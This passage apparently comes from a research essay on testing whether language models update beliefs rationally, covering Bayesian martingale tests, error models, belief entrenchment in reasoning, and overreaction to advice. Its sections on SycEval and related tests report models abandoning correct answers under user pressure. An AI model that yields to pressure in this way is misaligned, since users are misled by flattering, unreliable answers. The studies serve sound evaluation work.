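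The objection does not affect the 0.13 due to the seed. Runs with the same log and the same wording give the agent no new reason from outside, so people who disagree about how to divide the rest can still accept this figure. It can still include different considerations that come up in the model's own reasoning, or a deliberate choice to act at random.

Even the wording might be relevant, since "Is a rollback needed?" could suggest that the manager would rather avoid one. If so, an agent that rolls back less often is responding to a hint about what the manager wants, as a human employee might. In Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, people may disagree about what counts as a reason in the first place. The version that spells out the benefits of breaking the rule is supposed to leave the consequences unchanged, so a strict judge might say that it contains no new reason. Many people think we owe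 more to our families than to strangers, while others think that moral judgement should be impartial, so they would disagree about whether a shift of 10 points is responsiveness or bias.

One remedy is to have other people classify the changes. Kilov and colleagues had two experts check whether the added details were irrelevant, and after 30 cases the experts agreed almost completely. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check all their types of change, and three expert annotators for the riskiest ones, such as deleted words. They found that 99.8 per cent of the versions kept all the crucial information. Kunievsky and Evans also had people check their paraphrases. These checks are worth doing, especially if the raters classify each change before anyone has seen the models' answers. But they work best on the changes that least need checking. Nearly everyone agrees that a typo is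 irrelevant, whereas raters would probably split over the family version of a dilemma, and a majority vote would not settle the moral question.

A stronger remedy is to use facts that change the correct answer. A researcher could take a chemistry question whose answer is B and alter the temperature so that the answer becomes C. The temperature is then relevant as a matter of chemistry rather than opinion. She could also add a typo to the original question that leaves the answer at B. A good model should switch to C in the first case and stay at B in the second, so the test checks which answer the model changes to as well as whether it changes. It would also catch a model that had memorised the original question and ignored the new temperature.

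This works only for questions with a known answer, and it misses reasons that should shift a judgement without reversing it. If failed payments rise from 1 to 2 per cent, the agent should judge a fault slightly more likely, but perhaps not likely enough to roll back. Asking the agent for the probability of a fault would detect the change, but the researcher would then need a standard for how much that probability should change.

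She can calculate the results both ways for features that remain in dispute. In the family dilemmas, she would first count the response to family as a response to reasons, and then as arbitrary sensitivity. If one model is more responsive to reasons than another under both counts, the moral disagreement doesn't affect the comparison. If the order reverses, the ranking depends on whether the reader thinks family should count as a reason.

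## Can a change of mind be tested without knowing the right answer?

When slightly more payments fail, an agent should think a fault slightly more likely, and the rules of probability determine how much more likely. The same rules limit how a rational agent's beliefs can change over time. An observer can check whether an agent's beliefs break these limits without knowing the right answer or even what evidence the agent had.

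### Why a rational change of belief is unpredictable

Suppose the coding agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the checkout fault lies in the currency code. It runs a diagnostic program that gives the right verdict 80 per cent of the time. In 100 such cases, the fault would be in the currency code in 50, and the program would point there in 40 of those. It would also point there by mistake in 10 of the other 50. So if the program points to the currency code, the agent's belief should rise to 40/50, or 0.8. If it points elsewhere, the belief should fall to 0.2. This is Bayesian updating, and the general rule is:

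new belief = old belief × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true) / (overall chance of the evidence)

Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.3. The program will point to the currency code in 38 cases out of 100 (24 rightly and 14 wrongly), and the belief will rise to 24/38, about 0.63. In the other 62, it will fall to 6/62, about 0.10. The average of the new beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, the same as the starting belief.

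Statisticians call this the martingale property. A rational agent expects its belief tomorrow to be, on average, the same as its belief today. The agent in the example can predict that its belief will probably fall, but the possible rise is large enough to make the expected change zero. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already have grounds to be more confident now. The man who always plans to wait for $110 and always takes the $100 breaks a similar rule for choices, since anyone could have foreseen his change of plan.

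### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this property into a test. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the belief. Uncertainty is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the agent is certain. For a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

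The diagnostic program moves the belief from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, so the movement is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. If the belief instead drifts from 0.5 to 0.7 and back without evidence, the movement is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, but the reduction in uncertainty is 0.

A single record like that proves nothing, because two genuine pieces of evidence can conflict. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working paper, someone with a belief of 0.5 sees two signals, each right 75 per cent of the time.

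| The two signals | How often | Belief (or its mirror image) | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 5 in 8 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Conflict | 3 in 8 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A person who sees conflicting signals can change her mind twice and end up no wiser without making a mistake. Changes of mind have to balance against what is learned only on average, over many such people or many questions.

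A little algebra explains why it balances. For one step from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The martingale property makes p − q average zero for every p, so the whole expression averages zero too. But when p is exactly 0.5, the first factor is zero, so the step passes whatever q is. The move from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore could not have failed the test. An agent that always went from 0.5 to 0.75 would also pass, even though its changes are completely predictable. In effect, the test detects beliefs that tend to drift back towards 0.5 (too much movement) or away from it (too little).

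One record is sometimes enough to reject a Bayesian explanation. A Bayesian agent that starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth has an expected total movement of 0.25. Movement can't be negative, so a total of 5 or more can occur at most 5 per cent of the time, or the average would exceed 0.25. An agent that swung between 0.2 and 0.8 fourteen times would exceed that limit. Augenblick and Rabin lower the limit to 2.69 with a more careful proof. There is no matching limit for too little movement. For example, if a politician would lose an election after a single gaffe but never makes one, a Bayesian's estimate of his chances can rise in tiny daily steps until he wins, with very little total movement.

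### What excess movement can mean

Noise in the reported beliefs adds movement. If an agent's real belief stays at 0.6 but its reports scatter around it with a variance of 0.01, each step on average adds 0.02 to the movement and nothing to the fall in uncertainty.

Overreaction has the same effect without any randomness. Suppose the diagnostic program is right only 60 per cent of the time, but the agent treats it as right 80 per cent of the time. The belief still moves from 0.3 to either 0.63 or 0.10, but the program now points to the currency code in 46 cases out of 100 instead of 38. The average movement is 0.073 and the average fall in uncertainty is 0.056. Movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 31 per cent, although the agent always responds to the same evidence in the same way.

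A researcher who can restart the agent could distinguish overreaction from noise by giving it the same evidence from the same point many times. An overreacting agent would reach 0.63 every time, while a noisy agent's answers would vary.

An agent can also pass the test without responding well to evidence. Underreaction makes beliefs move too little and noise makes them move too much, so a noisy agent that also underreacts could score about right. An agent that never reads the log, or reads it and ignores it, gets a perfect score because its beliefs don't move and its uncertainty doesn't fall. Augenblick and Rabin defend this feature because people reasonably miss things, but it would hide an obvious failure in a coding agent that has the log in its context.

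In Augenblick and Rabin's largest set of human data, more than three thousand forecasters updated their probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 per cent more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Augenblick and Rabin doubt that careless reporting explains this. In their simulation, error alone could produce the result only if 95 per cent of the reports of a true belief of 0.5 were spread over a range nearly 0.5 wide. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a lasting trait, though that trait could be noisiness.

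### Separating slips from preferences

Many records contain choices but no probabilities. For these, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum uses a true-and-error model. It assumes a person has settled preferences within a short block of questions, but gives the wrong response to each question with some probability e.

If a person answers the same question twice, the two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip. If each answer has a chance e of being a slip, the chance that only the first is a slip is e(1 − e), and the chance that only the second is a slip is the same, so the answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). At e = 0.1 this is 0.18, whichever option the person prefers. So a researcher who finds that 18 per cent of pairs of answers differ can work out that e is 0.1 without knowing anybody's true preference.

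She can then ask whether an apparent inconsistency is larger than slips would produce. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, but slips on a tenth of their answers, will give three answers that form a circle 9 per cent of the time, mostly by slipping only on the last question. If asked the same questions again, they will give the same circle both times less than 1 per cent of the time. Someone whose preferences really are circular, and who slips equally often, would do so about 53 per cent of the time.

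Birnbaum (2013) traces the idea to Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who in 1971 wanted a clear baseline for judging reversals of preference between lotteries. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) applied it to 220 people who judged each choice four times, and found a rate of about 3 per cent for violations of transitivity. His version allowed two error rates for each choice, which makes the chance of disagreement depend on what people prefer. If those who prefer A err 10 per cent of the time and those who prefer B err 20 per cent of the time, two answers from the same person will differ in 18 per cent of cases in the first group and 32 per cent in the second.

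Other psychologists reject the assumption of a single true preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober assume that people draw a preference order from a mixture each time they choose. On their view, someone who picks A nine times in ten may prefer B the tenth time, rather than picking it by mistake. Repeating one question cannot distinguish varying preferences from a fixed preference with occasional mistakes, since both fit a nine-to-one split equally well.

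Birnbaum's model allows true preferences to change between blocks, so it is useful for detecting a goal shift. At e = 0.1, if a preference has reversed between two blocks, answers from those blocks will differ 82 per cent of the time, while answers from the same block will still differ only 18 per cent of the time.

For language models, separate runs of one prompt are independent, so there are no sessions to compare. If a model picks A in 90 per cent of its runs, the formula automatically gives e = 0.1, and calling A its true preference only describes the majority. To find a goal shift in the coding agent, a researcher would have to compare points within one long run. She could copy the run at each point and put each question to a fresh copy, so that no answer influences the next. If copies from the tenth step nearly always chose to correct the totals, and copies from the hundredth nearly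 always chose to tidy the code, she would have evidence of a new aim rather than a slip.

### Beliefs that harden during reasoning

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for predictable changes of belief in the reasoning of six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4. The models forecast events, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper. GPT-4o then scored, from 0 to 1, how strongly each step of the reasoning expressed a belief.

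The score comes from a regression, which fits a straight line to the relation between the starting belief and the change that follows:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

For a rational agent, M should be 0. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 will on average move up by 0.06 more than one that starts at 0.2. He et al. call a positive score belief entrenchment, because the model tends to move further towards whatever it already favours.

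With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the contested opinions. Each score covers a single reasoning step, so the effect could grow over many steps. When models debated copies of themselves instead, none of the 18 forecasting scores differed significantly from 0.

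Instructions made surprisingly little difference to the average score, which was 0.075 with no special prompt, 0.072 when the model was encouraged to think critically, and 0.082 when it was told to keep its first opinion. All three negative scores came from paper reviews under that last prompt, where one would least expect them.

Random error in the belief scores can't easily explain these results. If a starting score is too high by chance, the next one will usually be lower. This pushes M below 0, so noise would hide entrenchment.

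A bias shared by the judges is harder to exclude. Suppose a model's belief is fixed from the start, but its response opens with "there are arguments on both sides" and states a firm view only at the end. A judge would record the belief as growing steadily more extreme when only the tone had changed. He et al. checked GPT-4o's scores against those of other models and two human evaluators, and found correlations from 0.72 to 0.88. But all of these judges read the same cautious openings, so they could agree with one another and still share the bias.

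The link between the score and accuracy is some evidence that more than tone is involved. Forecasting set-ups with a score near 0 did slightly better than guessing 50 per cent every time, while those near 0.04 did worse. The researchers did not establish such a link for paper reviews, perhaps because committees' decisions are noisy.

Hägele and colleagues observed that variance grows with the length of reasoning, and these results suggest another way this could happen. Two runs might by chance lean in slightly different directions at first, and each might then strengthen its own leaning. Their final answers would be far apart even though neither run had changed direction. The method used by He and colleagues could be applied to repeated runs, although they did not make this comparison.

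### Advice from another model

In those experiments, the models reasoned without receiving new evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave models evidence of known strength and could therefore calculate how far each belief should move.

Researchers asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. A second prompt included an answer attributed to another model, along with that model's supposed accuracy on such questions, from 50 to 100 per cent. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. In half the conditions, they also hid the first answer from the model being tested. They put 2,000 questions to Google's Gemma 3 12B in all 36 conditions.

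If the model is 80 per cent sure of its answer and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees, Bayes' rule gives:

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should be less confident but keep its answer. In general, a Bayesian should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far too readily when it could not see its first answer.

| Accuracy of the opposing advice | Confidence below which a Bayesian would switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
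|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the most striking. The prompt said that 50 per cent was chance level, so the advice was no more informative than a coin toss and should have had no effect.

On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it only 1.095 times as much. The exact ratio calls for some caution because it is undefined for advice at chance level, where the correct change is zero. But the difference between the two kinds of advice is large, and a general tendency to overreact would not explain it, because that should affect both kinds.

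Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice in 39 per cent of cases when it could see its first answer, compared with 85 per cent when that answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 0.21, although its own earlier choice gave it almost no new information. The researchers checked that models were not simply copying the displayed answer. In a task that involved choosing which of two numbers was even, the model changed the displayed answer in about 75 per cent of cases when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one, but in only 9 per cent when it was the model's own.

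The design also includes a baseline for noise. When the answer was hidden and the adviser gave no answer, any change of mind came from sampling or from small differences between the prompts. Gemma's average confidence in this condition was almost exactly right. With opposing advice, it was 0.30 below the Bayesian figure, so most of the shift was a response to the advice. Gemma responded too strongly, but in the right direction, and it responded more to more accurate advisers.

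The Bayesian standard may be wrong to treat the adviser's mistakes as independent of Gemma's, because the prompt said that both models had learned from the same data. They might therefore share mistakes, which would make their agreement less informative. This objection does not justify Gemma's response to a coin toss.

### Correct and incorrect challenges

A user who disputes an answer is also giving advice, usually without saying how accurate they are. SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, measures how often models change their answers to mathematical and medical questions from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when challenged. According to *FIGS* (2026), the challenges have four levels. The first is a plain contradiction, and the later ones add a claim of expertise, a justification and finally an invented citation.

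SycEval counted 58 per cent of cases as sycophantic, meaning that the model gave in to the user. But most of these changes, 44 per cent of all cases, were from a wrong answer to a right one. *FIGS* objects that the overall figure doesn't distinguish correcting an answer after a valid challenge from giving in to pressure.

A correction may not be a response to reasons, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) repeats the SycEval design at successive stages of training in three model families. A language model writes the challenges, and it invents supporting evidence even when the answer it argues for is true. A tested model that corrects itself might have checked its working and found the mistake, or it might have changed its answer because of the invented evidence and been right by luck.

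To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know how many of the first answers were wrong, as well as the two totals. If three quarters were wrong, a model that gave in to 58 per cent of correct and incorrect challenges alike would have produced the same totals. If half were wrong, the models gave in to about 87 per cent of correct challenges and 29 per cent of incorrect ones, which would be good evidence that they were judging the challenges on their merits. A model that responds to reasons should give in more often to correct challenges than to incorrect ones that are equally confident and detailed.

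A test should also include a condition that simply repeats the question, as Kumaran and colleagues did in effect. Otherwise some of the changes may be noise. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), which builds challenges out of conflicting answers to multiple-choice questions, reduces this problem by having models always choose their most probable token. But one reply per question doesn't show whether a model was nearly certain or almost evenly split between answers, so slight pressure and a strong argument may produce the same recorded change.

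*The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, a 2026 test of ten models, uses medical conversations in which the user pushes back harder at each turn. It measures how much a model resists the user's view. Google's Gemini models resisted most, ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. An older Gemini model gave in most often in SycEval, but the two tests used different model versions and questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Measuring resistance has the opposite weakness to SycEval's total, because a model that ignored every correction would score highest.

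### Forecasts that should fit together

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models' forecasts of events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. They asked models related questions separately and checked whether the probabilities were consistent. If a model gives a 50 per cent chance that a law will pass and a 60 per cent chance that it will not, someone could sell it a bet on each outcome, each paying $1 if it wins, for a total of $1.10 and pay out only $1. The paper's main measure of inconsistency is the profit such a trader could guarantee, under trading rules that let the researchers add up results from all ten of their checks.

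The martingale property can be checked using forecasts made at the same time. Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 40 per cent chance of winning an election, but 60 per cent if its leader resigns and 30 per cent if he stays. If the forecaster thinks he is equally likely to resign or stay, it should expect its forecast to be 45 per cent on average after he decides. It therefore already expects to become more confident, which violates the property. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed this check on 47 per cent of questions from prediction markets and 45 per cent of questions from news articles. It failed the simpler check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 on 58 and 52 per cent, respectively.

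A model failed a check if its error was at least as large as giving 50 per cent to an event and 60 per cent to its opposite. Noise alone could cause many such failures. If a model's answers to each question scatter around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the sum of the two answers will differ from 100 by 10 points or more nearly half the time, even if its average answers add up to exactly 100. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts vary between runs, and for this reason they chose measures that grow gradually with the size of an error. To separate noise from lasting inconsistency, a researcher would ask each question many times and apply the checks to the averages.

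Forecasters with fewer inconsistencies were generally more accurate, but the relationship varied by check. It was strongest for the conditional-probability check, which tests whether the chance of one event, times the chance of a second given the first, equals the chance of both. Inconsistency on this check had a correlation with forecasting error of 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the expected-belief check, the correlations were 0.20 and −0.11.

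When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's probabilities to make them more consistent on a chosen check, neither the accuracy of its forecasts nor its consistency on other checks reliably improved. A forecaster that always answered 50 per cent would be useless, but it would pass seven of the ten checks, including the one on expected beliefs.

### More capable models

These studies provide little evidence on whether more capable models change their minds more or less rationally, which matters for testing the hot mess hypothesis. Paleka and colleagues say that better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting, and that this explains part of the correlation they found between the two. That counts against the hypothesis, but they offer it as a caution about their result and do not test whether consistency rises with capability.

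He and colleagues compare models but don't rank them by ability. Their scores allow a rough comparison by ability for two pairs of models, which is too few to establish a trend. DeepSeek built R1 by giving the base version of V3 further training in reasoning, and R1 was less entrenched than V3 in eight of nine comparisons of step-by-step reasoning. In the ninth, V3's score was strongly negative. Llama 4 Maverick was less entrenched than the smaller Llama 4 Scout on all three subjects without a special prompt, but more entrenched on two of them with the critical-thinking prompt.

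Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o, like Gemma, responded too strongly to opposing advice. They could not check o1-preview, the reasoning model in their set, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. A small DeepSeek model hardly followed the advice, so a more capable model may seem less steady because it can use what it reads. All of these models are now well behind the best ones.

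### Are the probabilities beliefs?

The studies obtain probabilities by asking the model for a number, calculating one from the probabilities of the answer tokens, or having a judge read the text. These methods can give very different results. Gemma's raw token probabilities were too extreme, so Kumaran and colleagues rescaled them to match how often it was right. A rescaled confidence of 0.77 corresponds to a raw probability of about 0.98, so Gemma would give the same answer in about 98 runs out of 100 but be right on only 77 per cent of such questions. Neither figure is obviously Gemma's real belief, and a measure of variance between runs would reflect only the raw probability.

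He and colleagues set the problem aside by studying expressed beliefs, which are the ones users read. This is reasonable when the worry is that a model will mislead people, because an inconsistent forecast harms a user who relies on it whether or not the model believes it.

For the hot mess hypothesis, which is about behaviour, it matters whether the probabilities guide what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The lower Gemma's confidence in its first answer, the more likely it was to change that answer later, even when the answer was hidden and Gemma received no advice.

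A researcher could check this with the rollback agent, which, given its costs, should roll back once it puts the chance of a fault above 10 per cent. She would ask one copy of the agent for the probability and another for the decision, so that neither answer could influence the other. If the agent put the chance at 30 per cent but usually left the software running, it would not be acting on its stated beliefs. Its stated probabilities might then fail the movement test even though its decisions were steady, or pass even though its decisions were erratic.
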